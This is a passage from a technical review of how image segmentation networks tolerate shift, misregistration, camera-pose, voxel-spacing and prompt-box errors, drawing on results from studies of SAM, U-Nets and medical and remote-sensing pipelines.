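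In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) built such layers into a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. They chose a version called XCiT, which multiplies pairs of feature channels and adds up the products over the whole image, so a shift doesn't change the sum. Consistency under half-pixel shifts rose from 89.8% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. The worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts, of up to six pixels in each direction, lowered the accuracy of the standard network to 70.9% and that of the alias-free one to 81.3%. The alias-free network took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard one on the same machine.

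| Remedy | Task | Shifts | Without remedy | With remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Classification | Whole-pixel, wrap-around | 90.9% | 98.2% | Chaman and Dokmanić |
| Adaptive grid | Classification | Whole-pixel, wrap-around | 90.9% | 100% | Chaman and Dokmanić |
| Low-pass filter | Classification | Whole-pixel, ordinary | 90.8% | 95.1% | Chaman and Dokmanić |
| Adaptive grid | Classification | Whole-pixel, ordinary | 90.8% | 95.1% | Chaman and Dokmanić |
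| Learned grid | Segmentation | Whole-pixel, wrap-around | 95.4% | 100% | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues |
| Adaptive grid | Classification | Half-pixel, wrap-around | 89.8% | 94.0% | Michaeli and Soudry |
| Alias-free layers | Classification | Half-pixel, wrap-around | 89.8% | 99.4% | Michaeli and Soudry |

In a wrap-around shift, pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other, as in the eight-pixel example. No instrument produces such shifts, but they simplify proofs because no image content is lost. The scores of 100% hold only for wrap-around shifts. In ordinary shifts, new content enters at the border and its influence spreads further inwards with each layer. With these shifts, the adaptive grid did no better than a strong low-pass filter.

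The same thing happened in segmentation. Under ordinary shifts, and ignoring border pixels, a DeepLabv3+ network with learned grids had a consistency of 97.98%, while one with only an improved low-pass filter had 97.83%. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also list 95.5% for the network with neither, but they took that figure from an earlier paper that did not release its code for measuring consistency. Using their own version of the measure, they scored the filtered network 1.5 points higher than that paper did, so part of the apparent gain over 95.5% may come from the difference in measurement.

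For a factory, the steel strips are the more relevant test, because they involve segmentation and ordinary shifts. Qu and colleagues compared several remedies there, including their own, CAPS. It blends the four possible grids with weights that strongly favour one of them, and it ignores the outer part of the image when calculating the weights, since that is where new content enters. The study reports the variance of the defect's predicted area over all positions of the window. Taking square roots gives the typical variation in pixels:

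| Network | Mean IoU, defect in the middle | Variation in area, defect in the middle | Variation in area, defect near the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard U-Net | 69.8% | 10.2 pixels | 11.5 pixels |
| U-Net with low-pass filter | 73.2% | 5.0 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
| U-Net with adaptive grid | 68.4% | 3.0 pixels | 6.0 pixels |
| U-Net with learned grid | 72.0% | 3.7 pixels | 4.5 pixels |
| U-Net with CAPS | 78.2% | 1.6 pixels | 1.9 pixels |

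The adaptive grid was steadier than the filter in the middle of the image and slightly less steady near the border, as expected from how it works. Higher accuracy did not guarantee steadiness. A much larger network based on Segment Anything had a mean IoU of 79.4% in the middle of the image, slightly higher than that of CAPS, but its areas varied by 4.3 pixels.

These numbers come from very few defects. The collection has only 35 photographs, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing, so the table covers thousands of window positions on only three or four strips. On a collection of 2,500 photographs of solar panels, the benefits were much smaller. CAPS reduced the variation from 8.6 pixels to 6.5, but the low-pass filter increased it to 9.6. CAPS was also slower than the standard U-Net, taking 9.2 milliseconds per image instead of 3.7 at the smallest image size. A factory should therefore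 test a remedy on its own parts before accepting the slowdown.

### When two images do not line up

Some segmenters take several images of the same place and compare or combine them pixel by pixel. In change detection, the simplest example, the network receives two aerial photographs from different dates and marks the pixels where something has changed.

Misregistration can make unchanged objects appear to have changed. If a square building 20 pixels wide appears two pixels further right in the second photograph, it seems to have lost a strip of 40 pixels on one side and gained a strip of 40 on the other. Together, these false changes equal 20% of the building's area. The same shift across a river five pixels wide would produce false changes equal to 80% of its area.

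Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection*, measured how well a network copes with such offsets. Their network, SEED, processes both dates with the same weights and swaps some of the features between them, which makes sense only if the same pixel shows the same place in both. They shifted the second photograph to the right by up to 8 pixels, where a pixel covers less than a metre of ground. The results are IoU scores in percent:

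| Dataset | 0 pixels | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PX-CLCD (farmland) | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| LEVIR-CD (buildings) | 86.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| SYSU-CD (mixed changes) | 70.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| WaterCD (water) | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 72.3 | about 70 |

Farmland was barely affected, but water lost more than 4 points at the smallest shift and 12 at six pixels. This may be because changed fields are broad blocks, while changes in water are often narrow strips along a bank.

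The team applied the same shift to the training images, so each column describes a different network, trained with exactly that offset. The rows therefore show how well a network can adapt to a constant, systematic misregistration, not how sensitive one trained network is to increasing shifts. A network trained on aligned pairs would probably do worse at a 4-pixel offset than the table suggests, as would any network whose offsets varied from pair to pair. Retraining also adds some randomness, which may be why the SYSU-CD score was slightly higher at six pixels than at four.

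In medicine, the second image often helps to segment the first. Surgeons can take a cone-beam CT scan during an operation with a mobile machine, but the image quality is poor. The patient usually also has a good CT scan from before the operation, which shows the same organs in a slightly different position. *Multimodal Learning With Intraoperative CBCT & Variably Aligned Preoperative CT Data* (Tschuchnig, Steininger and Gadermayr, 2024) tested whether a U-Net segments the liver and its tumours better with the earlier scan as a second channel, and how much misalignment it tolerates.

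They started from 131 CT scans and simulated the cone-beam versions from them, using between 490 X-ray projections for the best quality and 32 for the poorest. They then rotated, stretched and shifted the original CT scans by random amounts up to a limit. The table gives Dice scores, with each limit described by its rotation and scaling:

| Earlier CT scan | Liver, best quality | Liver, poorest quality | Tumour, best quality | Tumour, poorest quality |
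|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.784 | 0.165 | 0.029 |
| Perfectly aligned | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.330 | 0.297 |
| Up to 2.8° and 6% | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Up to 5.6° and 13% | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.181 | 0.171 |
| Up to 11° and 25% | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.096 | 0.107 |
| Up to 22.5° and 50% | 0.906 | 0.806 | 0.154 | 0.051 |

For the liver, adding even a badly aligned CT scan was better than adding none. Tumours are smaller and need better alignment. With good cone-beam images, a perfectly aligned CT scan doubled the tumour score, but the mildest misalignment removed almost nine tenths of that gain. At 11 degrees of misalignment, adding the CT scan made the score worse than using the cone-beam images alone.

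Oddly, with the best images, the largest misalignment did less harm than the next largest. The liver score rose from 0.895 to 0.906 and the tumour score from 0.096 to 0.154. With the poorest images, both scores kept falling. Tschuchnig and his co-authors suggest that a network learns to ignore a severely misaligned scan, whereas a moderately misaligned one still interferes with training, but they did not test this.

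As in the change-detection study, each network was trained on the kind of misalignment used in its test. The exception was an extra test with elastic distortion, which bends the scan instead of moving it as a block and was not part of the training. The mildest distortion made almost no difference, but the next level lowered the average Dice by 0.023 for the liver and 0.032 for tumours. The test set was a tenth of the scans, or about 13 patients, so small differences between rows mean little.

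To test how a trained segmenter responds to misregistration, a tester has to keep its weights fixed and shift one channel while leaving the other channel and the reference mask in place. Scoring the segmenter without the shifted channel, if it can run that way, is also useful, because the extra image stops helping at the offset where the scores with and without it are equal.

### When the recorded camera pose is wrong

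A robot that explores a building has to combine what it sees from many places into one map. *From Visual Geometry Evidence to Embodied Semantic Occupancy Memory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called GEM-Occ. For each image, a network predicts how far away every visible surface is and what it belongs to, such as a wall or a chair. The software uses the supplied camera pose to place these surfaces in a shared three-dimensional map. If a new surface lies close enough to a stored one, the software merges them. If the camera now sees through a place where the map contains a surface, the software lowers the probability that anything is there.

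A pose error does not change the image, so the map can be wrong even when the predictions for each image are perfect. GEM-Occ's reported mean IoU over 11 classes for whole buildings is 46.70% with correct poses, 40.33% with a position error of 0.1 m, and 34.54% with an error of 0.2 m. The loss is about 6 percentage points for each 0.1 m, with no sign of a range in which small errors are harmless.

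A simpler version of the system, which stores its surfaces in one unorganised list, scores 43.1% with correct poses. An error of 10 cm therefore lowers the score by more than the improved memory raises it. With an error of 20 cm, GEM-Occ scores slightly below the 35.6% that a much cruder method achieves with correct poses.

As with the displaced squares, the same position error lowers IoU most for the smallest objects. A 0.1 m shift reduces the IoU of a wall 0.2 m thick to 0.33, but that of a cupboard 0.6 m deep only to 0.71. A 0.2 m shift reduces the wall's IoU to zero and the cupboard's to 0.5.

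The harm also depends on whether the images share the error. If every pose is off by the same 0.1 m, the map is internally consistent but in the wrong place, which may not matter to a robot that navigates with the same faulty coordinates. If the error changes from image to image, one wall can appear as two, and a line of sight from a misplaced camera can erase a real surface from the map. A test should therefore imitate the robot's own positioning errors, which often build up gradually along the route.

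Errors in the camera's direction need a separate test because their effect grows with distance. An error of 1 degree shifts an object's measured position by less than 2 cm if the object is 1 m away, and by almost 9 cm if it is 5 m away.

### Showing that a tilt makes no difference

Some tests are meant to show that a position error is harmless. To test TissUnet, a network that segments tissues on head MRI scans, its developers simulated a 5-degree head tilt on 108 scans and compared the tissue volumes before and after. The paper's text reports volume changes under 3%, but its table lists one of 3.19%.

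The discrepancy is small, and whether it matters depends on how a doctor uses the volumes. Volume is a sensible output to check, since tilting a head doesn't change how much tissue it contains. But it is a weak test of position, because a mask keeps its volume if it gains tissue on one side and loses the same amount on the other.

A non-significant difference does not establish that the tilt has no effect, because data that are compatible with an average change of zero may be equally compatible with a change that matters. Suppose the tilt changes the volume by 1.5% on average over 108 scans, and the changes have a standard deviation of 10%. The standard error is 10 / √108 = 0.96%, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4% to 3.4%, so the true average change could well be above 3%.

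This problem is worse in small studies, where a model can more easily appear stable. With 10 scans and the same spread, the average change would have to exceed 7% to be significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the average change is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The test requires

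- a margin that the users of the volumes set before anyone sees the results
- the change in each scan, since the spread of these changes determines the width of the interval
- enough scans to make the interval narrower than the margin.

With a margin of ±3%, the example above fails, because its 90% interval runs from −0.1% to 3.1%. If the true average change were zero and the standard deviation 10%, a study would need about 120 scans for a 90% chance of passing. An observed average change of 3.19% would fail with any number of scans, because the interval always contains the observed average.

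The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. If the average change over 108 scans is 0.5% with a standard deviation of 2%, the difference is clearly significant, but the 90% interval is only 0.2% to 0.8%, so the tilt has a real effect that is too small to matter on average.

Even then, the result applies to the average, not to each patient. If the changes in that last example follow a Gaussian distribution, about 15% of patients have a change of more than 3%. A hospital that relies on individual volumes should also set a limit on that share.

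## Errors of scale

A scale error makes an object look larger or smaller than it is. The instrument may have magnified the object, as when a slab of wax sits closer to the camera than planned, or the file header may contain the wrong pixel size for an otherwise correct image. Lowering the resolution also makes an object span fewer pixels, so it is easy to mistake for a scale error, but it removes detail as well, and the header normally records the change.

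### One pipeline, three kinds of change

Many segmentation pipelines begin by resampling every image to a fixed spacing, which is the distance between neighbouring pixels or voxels. The software reads the recorded spacing from the header and interpolates new values at the fixed spacing. Suppose an object has a true length L, the true spacing is s, the header records h and the fixed spacing is t. The object spans L/s voxels before resampling, and afterwards it spans

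(L/s) × (h/t) = (L/t) × (h/s)

The network expects L/t voxels, so it receives the object at h/s times the right size. For an organ 100 mm long and a fixed spacing of 1 mm:

| Scan | True spacing | Recorded spacing | Voxels before resampling | Voxels after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 mm | 2 mm | 50 | 100 |
| Header 3% too large | 2 mm | 2.06 mm | 50 | 103 |
| Image magnified by 3% | 1.94 mm | 2 mm | 51.5 | 103 |
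| Half the resolution | 4 mm | 4 mm | 25 | 100 |

If the pipeline resamples images, a header error and magnification have the same effect on the network's input. A tester can therefore simulate magnification by editing the header, which avoids interpolating the image twice. Without resampling, magnification still changes the network's input, but a header error only affects later calculations, such as the volume.

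The coarse scan reaches the network at the right size but without fine detail. *Fitting Segmentation Networks on Varying Image Resolutions using Splatting* (Brudfors, Balbastre and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four values, 10, 11, 12 and 13, spaced 2.5 mm apart. Linear interpolation to 1 mm turns them into 10, 10.4, 10.8, 11.2, 11.6, 12, 12.4 and 12.8, which doubles the number of values but adds no information. If the header had wrongly listed the spacing as 5 mm, the same four values would have filled 16 places just as smoothly, so the mistake could not be detected from the resampled values alone.

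Aerial photographs taken at different resolutions differ in both the size of objects in pixels and the detail visible in them. In *Scale-aware Neural Network for Semantic Segmentation of Multi-resolution Remote Sensing Images* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with 0.25 m pixels and tested them on others with 0.5 m pixels. A car 4 m long spans 16 pixels in the first set and 8 in the second. Enlarging the coarser photograph makes the car 16 pixels long again but doesn't recover lost detail, such as its windows. Their own network has one component for the variation in size and another for the lost detail.

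### How large real scale errors are

An MRI scanner uses magnetic field gradients to locate signals, so a gradient of the wrong strength stretches or shrinks the image along one axis. In *Efficient gradient calibration based on diffusion MRI*, Teh, Maguire and Schneider (2016) deliberately miscalibrated the gradients by up to 5% and measured errors of −5.5% to +4.5% in the dimensions of a test object. Errors after calibration are much smaller. In *Multicenter Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy of MRI Protocols Used in Experimental Stroke*, the median errors of a newly calibrated scanner stayed within ±1% along all three axes for six months, although the error along one axis drifted from −0.41% to −0.86%.

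Scale error appears to depend on the scanner rather than the type of scan. In *Is Your System Calibrated?*, two types of scan on the same system gave scale factors that differed by at most 0.06%. A reasonable error model for MRI therefore draws one scale factor per axis and applies it to every patient until the next calibration. This model covers only part of the distortion, since *Effect of geometric distortion correction on thickness and volume measurements* lists linear scale errors as one of six sources.

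Header errors can be of a similar size. *Easier said than done*, an account of preparing about 1,000 skull CT scans for research, describes a scan that the software gave a slice spacing of 0.584 mm instead of 0.60 mm. Correcting the spacing increased one measurement by 2.8%, from 173.3 to 178.2 mm. The error affected only some scans in the collection, so it would also have distorted comparisons between skulls.

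### A wrong volume from a correct mask

Software calculates a volume by multiplying the number of voxels in the mask by the volume of one voxel:

V = N × h_x × h_y × h_z

If the recorded spacing is 3% too large along every axis, the calculated volume is 9.3% too large (1.03³ = 1.093). A tumour of 20,000 voxels, each truly 1 mm³, then measures 21.9 cm³ instead of 20 cm³, but the Dice score stays the same. If the previous scan had a correct header, the error would look to a doctor like tumour growth.

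Resampling doesn't expose the problem. If the network segments the enlarged tumour perfectly, its mask has 9.3% more voxels on the fixed grid. After the software maps it back to the original grid, the mask fits the tumour exactly, so Dice is 1 but the volume is still 9.3% too large.

The effect on volume also depends on how many axes share the error. The skull scan's spacing was wrong along only one axis, which changes a volume by 2.8%. If each axis has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3%, the standard deviation of the volume is about 3% × √3 = 5.2%. If all three axes share the same error, it is about 9%. A tester who draws the three errors separately when they have a common cause would underestimate the standard deviation of the volume by about 40%.

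If the mask was right, simple division can correct the volume once the true spacing is known, but it cannot restore lost resolution. *Volume assessment accuracy in computed tomography* reports average volume errors for spheres of known size, ranging from −1.5% (spheres 19.1 mm wide, slices 0.625 mm thick) to −94.9% (spheres 6.4 mm wide, slices 5 mm thick). Other scan settings also differed, so slice thickness may not explain the whole gap. The smallest spheres, 3.2 mm wide, were detected in only 63 of 180 cases, and the averages exclude the missed ones.

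### Why a network can miss an object of the wrong size

A convolutional filter stays the same size even when the objects in an image get larger. For example, when a filter with the weights −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 slides along a row of pixels that are 1 inside a bright bar and 0 outside it, its largest response is 3 for a bar three pixels wide and at most 2 for any other width. If the next layer subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, only the three-pixel bar produces a nonzero output. That output shifts along with the bar when the bar moves, but it drops to zero if the bar is widened by one pixel.

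A real network has many filters for different sizes, so it can handle some variation in scale, but its field of view also limits it. Cai, Fan and Fang (2022), in *SBSS*, found that the best scale for segmenting objects in street and aerial images depended on their class. They reason that shrinking an image helps the network take in a large object whole, while enlarging it keeps small objects from disappearing when the network coarsens its grid. The same scale error could therefore improve the masks of buildings and damage those of cars, and an average over classes would hide both effects.

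Ignoring size altogether isn't always desirable. Joutard, Pietsch and Prevost (2024) point out in *HyperSpace* that size can be an essential clue, for instance in telling vertebrae apart. A segmenter should nearly always be shift equivariant, but it may need to respond to a change of scale.

Their results on spinal MRI scans show how much a mismatch in pixel spacing can matter. The spacing within a slice ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 mm. A U-Net trained at one fixed spacing had a Dice score of 0.91 when they resampled the test scans to that spacing, and 0.14 when they left the scans at their original spacings. On heart scans, whose spacing varied much less, the scores were 0.74 and 0.73.

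Developers often enlarge and shrink training images at random so that the network learns to handle several scales. On the spine scans, this raised the score without resampling from 0.14 to 0.86. But all the methods that worked at the original spacing did badly on images much finer than those in training, probably because the network was too shallow to take in enough of the anatomy. The network trained with random scaling also deteriorated quickly on spine and heart images coarser than those in training.

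Yan, Zhuo and Xie (2026), in *LatticeRank*, varied the training range directly. They started from MRI scans of the hippocampus with a 1 mm spacing, and made coarser versions by increasing only the distance between slices. The hippocampus therefore became flatter, measured in voxels, as well as less detailed. Their method makes two coarser versions of each training scan and penalises the network if its mask for the coarser of the two disagrees with its mask for the original. The table gives the average Dice score on 40 test cases at spacings of 4 and 5 mm:

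| Slice spacing in training | Treatment of the test scans | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | None | 0.02 |
| 1 to 2 mm, LatticeRank | None | 0.07 |
| 1 to 3 mm, ordinary reference masks | None | 0.25 |
| 1 to 3 mm, LatticeRank | None | 0.38 |
| 1 mm grid | Resampled to 1 mm | 0.70 |

Extending the training range from 2 to 3 mm helped far more than changing the method, though neither range included the test spacings. In the last row, resampling restored the proportions, but Dice was still about 0.18 below the 0.88 measured at the original 1 mm. This gap reflects the detail lost in coarse slices, and wrong proportions account for most of the remaining loss in the other rows. The split is approximate because the network in the last row took over four times as long to train as the one in the first, which suggests that it had also trained on resampled coarse scans.

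### The coronary study

*Beyond Segmentation* (Leccardi, Moglia and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained network, SwinUNETR-V2, at a series of wrong spacings. Its task was to locate two landmarks in CT scans of the heart, the left and right coronary ostia, which are the openings where the coronary arteries leave the aorta. Others use the same network design for segmentation, but here it produced a map of scores for each opening, and the software took the highest peak as the opening's position.

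The team trained the network on scans resampled to 0.5 mm, then tested it, without retraining, on 58 scans resampled to coarser spacings. At 1.0 mm, for example, every structure spans half as many voxels in each direction as it did in training. The team counted errors over 5 mm as failures. It called a result optimal if the error was at most 1.08 mm on the right and 1.45 mm on the left, because an error that small probably puts the point inside the opening.

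| Test spacing | Apparent size | Median error, right / left | Failures, right / left | Patients with both points optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 100% | 0.74 / 0.85 mm | 0% / 0% | 69.0% |
| 0.6 mm | 83% | 0.86 / 1.03 mm | 0% / 0% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 mm | 71% | 0.82 / 1.06 mm | 0% / 1.7% | 51.7% |
| 0.8 mm | 63% | 1.02 / 1.27 mm | 0% / 3.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.9 mm | 56% | 1.18 / 1.74 mm | 1.7% / 6.9% | 25.9% |
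| 1.0 mm | 50% | 1.56 / 2.35 mm | 3.4% / 22.4% | 8.6% |
| 1.5 mm | 33% | 93.7 / 87.8 mm | 100% / 100% | 0% |

At 0.6 mm the network lost precision but did not fail on any scan, and at 1.5 mm it failed on every scan. At 1.0 mm the median error for the left opening was 2.35 mm, but the mean was 19.5 mm because some failures placed the peak on other structures up to 160 mm away.

Lost detail could have caused these failures, so the comparison with retrained networks is essential. A network trained and tested at 1.0 mm had no failures, and both points were optimal in 69.0% of patients, the same share as at 0.5 mm. A network trained and tested at 1.5 mm also had no failures. The coarser scans therefore still contained enough information to find the openings, and the mismatch in spacing caused the failures. However, the mismatch both made the anatomy smaller in voxels and put more of it in each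 block the network processes, because a block of 128 voxels per side covers 64 mm per side at the training spacing and 128 mm at 1.0 mm.

For someone who tolerates no failures, the limit lies between 0.6 mm, where structures look 17% too small, and 0.7 mm, where they look 29% too small. That limit is uncertain because the 1.7% failure rate at 0.7 mm comes from a single opening in one patient. The test also used only one training run of one network. The smallest mismatch tested is several times larger than the 3% header error in the skull scan, so the results provide little evidence about errors of that size.

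Leccardi and colleagues concluded that their pipeline requires a correct spacing in the header. In a pipeline that resamples to 0.5 mm, their 1.0 mm test corresponds to a header that gives half the true spacing. Errors in the other direction may be just as likely. If the header is missing and the software assumes 1 mm when the voxels are really 0.4 mm wide, the anatomy looks two and a half times too large. The team did not test finer spacings, which would enlarge the anatomy like this.

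A segmenter might also fail more gradually than a landmark detector, because a mask can lose part of an object and keep the rest, while a landmark is either near the right place or on another structure. The spine and hippocampus results confirm that segmentation can collapse when the scale is wrong, but the spacings at which the coronary network failed don't apply to other tasks.

### Remedies, and what happens when the header is wrong

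Resampling every scan to the same spacing is the standard remedy. In *Towards Voxel Spacing Consistency for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues found that resampling raised nnU-Net's Dice score on spine scans from 0.816 to 0.891 and lowered its HD95 from 14.2 to 4.9 mm. Their method, which uses a trained network to fill in the missing slices, reached 0.906 and 3.5 mm. The spine test set had only 10 scans, but results on brain vessels and brain tumours ranked the three approaches in the same order. More than one set of slices could fit the same scan, so the added detail is an informed guess.

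If the spacing recorded in the image header is wrong, resampling scales objects to the wrong size. Without resampling, the network would have received the intended image.

HyperSpace instead gives the spacing to the network. A small second network calculates all the weights of a U-Net from the three voxel dimensions, so the filters for 1 mm scans differ from those for 3 mm scans. On the spine scans at their original spacings, HyperSpace scored 0.87, against 0.86 for random scaling and 0.91 for resampling. Outside the trained range of spacings, its score fell on the spine and heart, though less than that of random scaling.

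If the header gives the wrong voxel spacing, HyperSpace calculates filters for the wrong object size. Joutard and colleagues suggest that a user could adjust the spacing by hand when it is missing or incorrect, but they report no test of this, and someone would first have to notice the error. A tester can easily measure the model's sensitivity to such errors by changing only the three spacing values and leaving the image unchanged.

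Scale-aware pretraining brings the scale in earlier, before the network learns to segment. Reed, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-MAE*, trained a vision transformer on satellite images by hiding most of each image and having the network reconstruct it. A transformer needs a code for each patch's position. Theirs consists of sines and cosines of

(g/G) × pos / 10000^(2i/D)

where pos is the patch's position, g is the width of a pixel on the ground, G is a reference width of 1 m, i numbers the components of the code and D is its length. The tenth patch in an image with 0.6 m pixels therefore gets the same code as the twentieth in an image with 0.3 m pixels, because both are equally far from the edge on the ground.

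After further training to outline buildings, the network's mean IoU was 0.9 points higher than the next best method's at full resolution, and 1.7 points higher when the team halved the image size. A false value of g would give each patch the code for a different distance. Reed and colleagues did not deliberately test false values, but some of the collections they used to test classification had mixed, unrecorded pixel sizes, so they assumed one approximate value for each collection. The method still did better on average, which suggests that a rough value may be enough, at least for classifying whole images.

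| Remedy | Use of the recorded spacing | Effect of a wrong header on the mask | Effect on the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a fixed spacing | Resizes the image | Object reaches the network at the wrong size | Wrong |
| HyperSpace | Sets the network's weights | Filters suit the wrong size | Wrong |
| Scale-MAE | Sets the position codes | Codes give the wrong distances; size of the effect unknown | Wrong |
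| Random scaling in training, no resampling | None | None | Wrong |

Random scaling is the only one of these whose mask doesn't depend on the header, although the volume still does. Software can catch some header errors by comparing entries in the file. For the jaw scans in *CT-Based Lesion Volume as an Independent Predictor of Surgical Recurrence*, software calculated the distance between slices from their recorded positions instead of relying on the stated slice thickness. The two values may legitimately differ because slices can overlap or leave gaps, so a mismatch like the one in the skull scan needs investigation before anyone changes either value. Magnification leaves no such inconsistency in the file, so detecting it requires scanning an object of known size.

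## Errors in the boxes and points that prompt a model

A box prompt consists of four numbers, the positions of its left, right, top and bottom edges, and a point prompt consists of two, its coordinates. A person or a detector, which is a model that finds objects and draws boxes around them, measures these numbers on the image. Every prompt therefore has an error, which is its difference from the tightest box around the object or from an agreed point inside it. A tester with reference masks can record this error for each object.

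### Slips and differences of opinion

Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, asked 20 medical students to mark bones and implants on CT slices. The instructions defined the correct box as the tightest one and the correct point as the pixel farthest from the object's edge, and the students first practised with feedback. Despite this training, the models segmented less well with the students' prompts than with ideal ones. Some slices appeared twice without the students knowing, so the study could separate variation within one person from differences between people. Two models gave consistent masks when the same student repeated a prompt, but not when a different student placed it.

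Part of the error therefore depends on who draws the box. Someone who habitually draws loose boxes will make every box too large, so a simulation should sample that habit once per person and a smaller error once per box.

People also disagree because some objects have no clear edge. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, call this prompt ambiguity, and distinguish it from the slips of a hand aiming for a particular box. If B is the intended box, Δ the slip and S(I, B) the model's output for image I, the variance of the output is approximately

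E_B[Var_Δ S(I, B + Δ)] + Var_B[S(I, B)]

The first term is the average effect of slips, and it is the only one that a better mouse reduces. The second term is the effect of different intentions.

To measure the effect of slips, the team found the tolerance from the sensitivity curve for each image, which is the smallest slip that changes the mask by more than a set limit. They tested MobileSAM, a small version of the Segment Anything model (SAM), on MRI scans of the bladder. Dice averaged 0.73 on images with low ambiguity and high tolerance, and 0.29 on images with high ambiguity and low tolerance. The ambiguity estimate is questionable, though, because the network that produces it was trained on one box per image. The training data therefore had no examples of two people disagreeing, and the estimate may partly measure how hard a box is to guess from the image.

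### How people draw boxes

For the BREPS study, Moskalenko and colleagues showed each participant an image for three seconds, then greyed out everything except the target region for another three. The full image then returned without the highlighting, and the participant dragged one box around the object. Each person drew ten boxes, giving 25,000 in total, or 50 per image. Removing the highlighting stopped people from tracing it, but drawing from memory may have added errors that a doctor looking straight at a tumour wouldn't make.

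For the same model and object, the IoU of the mask varied by about 15% from one person's box to another's. The average loss compared with tight boxes was much smaller. On seven collections of everyday images, the largest version of SAM had a mean IoU of 85.4% with tight boxes, 81.9% with boxes drawn on desktop computers and 81.4% with boxes drawn on phones. Most of the other models lost between 3 and 6 points.

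A good box did not reliably produce a good mask. On most of the datasets, the correlation between box quality and mask quality was 0.4 or less. To find out why, the team tried boxes of every width and height centred on a few objects, with about a million runs per object. Large ranges of box sizes gave good masks, but the ranges ended abruptly and contained holes where the masks were bad, so two boxes that differed by one pixel could give very different masks. Averaging over many boxes hides these holes, which makes a sensitivity curve look gentler than what a single user may experience. Because of the holes, software also can't catch bad masks just by checking whether the box looks sensible.

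### The worst box that someone might draw

Trying every possible box takes too long, so Moskalenko and colleagues wrote a search for the most harmful one. It starts from the tight box and moves the edges in 50 small steps, using the model's gradients to find the direction that lowers Dice most. To keep the box from sliding off the object, the search also favours boxes whose distance from the tight box is common among the boxes participants drew. This distance is one minus the IoU of the two boxes, plus small terms for differences in their centres and proportions. Over all participants, it roughly followed a Gamma distribution with shape 1.789, scale 0.121 and mean 0.22.

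The boxes found in this way lowered the mask's IoU by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with the tight box. The opposite search, for the best box, raised it by about 3 points.

This is an adversarial search kept close to measured human error. Its result has no probability attached, and a 30-point loss would be typical only if users drew something close to their unluckiest box every time. Results for two models on the COCO photographs, in percent, show how much this matters:

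| Model | Tight box | Users' boxes | Worst box found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (ViT-H) | 87.5 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| SAM 2.1 (Hiera-L) | 87.8 | 85.5 | 59.8 |

The users' boxes cover only 50 of the 800 objects, so the columns are not exactly comparable. But the models are almost equal in the first two columns and 15 points apart in the third. The older model is therefore the safer choice where a single bad mask would be a serious problem.

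The search can be too harsh or too lenient. It penalises unusual boxes but does not forbid them, so it may accept an unlikely box that does enough damage. It also treats all boxes at the same distance from the tight one as equally likely, although people may draw loose boxes more often than boxes that cut into the object. The search can also miss the worst box. For MobileSAM on the GrabCut photographs, the boxes it chose as worst scored 96.2%, more than the 94.8% for tight boxes. It would also be useful to report what share of the 50 human boxes per image led to an unacceptable mask.

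### A lead that depends on the noise level

Most tests add random noise to the tight box instead. In the usual error model, the centre of the box shifts in a random direction by a percentage of the diagonal, and the sides grow or shrink by the same percentage of their length. At 10% noise, a box 100 pixels square shifts by 14 pixels and its sides become 90 or 110 pixels long.

Traub and Butz (2025), in *Looking Locally*, used this model to compare promptable segmenters on six datasets, including their own network, FLIP. Their results are mean IoU in percent:

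| Model | No noise | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSAM-x | 48.87 | 48.79 | 48.58 | 47.64 | 43.63 |
| MobileSAM | 71.27 | 70.85 | 69.26 | 62.81 | 44.34 |
| SAM-H | 75.36 | 75.08 | 73.94 | 67.91 | 47.43 |
| FLIP-Tiny, box prompt | 76.09 | 71.20 | 64.04 | 50.47 | 30.76 |
| FLIP-Large, box prompt | 79.53 | 68.55 | 56.38 | 41.98 | 26.34 |

MobileSAM leads FastSAM-x by 22 points with tight boxes, but by only 0.7 points when the boxes have 20% noise. FastSAM first segments the whole image and then uses the box to choose among the resulting masks, so a misplaced box often still selects the same mask. MobileSAM uses the box to produce the mask, so it is more sensitive to errors in the box.

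FLIP-Large drops from first place to last when the boxes are inaccurate. It uses the box to select which parts of the image to process in detail, and sets every pixel outside the box to background. If the box misses a third of an object, the mask must miss that third too. The last stage of its training also used exact boxes, which did little to prepare it for inaccurate ones.

Whether these reversals matter depends on how often people make such errors, which we can estimate from the BREPS distribution. For a square object, about half of the human boxes are at least as far from the tight box as one with 5% noise, about a fifth are at least as far as one with 10% noise, and about 4% are at least as far as one with 20%. Weighting the results in the table by how often errors of each size occur gives a mean IoU of roughly 70% for SAM-H, 65% for MobileSAM, 55% for FLIP-Large and 48% for FastSAM-x.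 These figures are rough because real objects are rarely square and human errors don't follow the noise model exactly. They suggest that with human boxes, MobileSAM would keep most of its lead over FastSAM-x, but FLIP-Large would lose its lead over SAM-H, which is already ahead at 2.5% noise.

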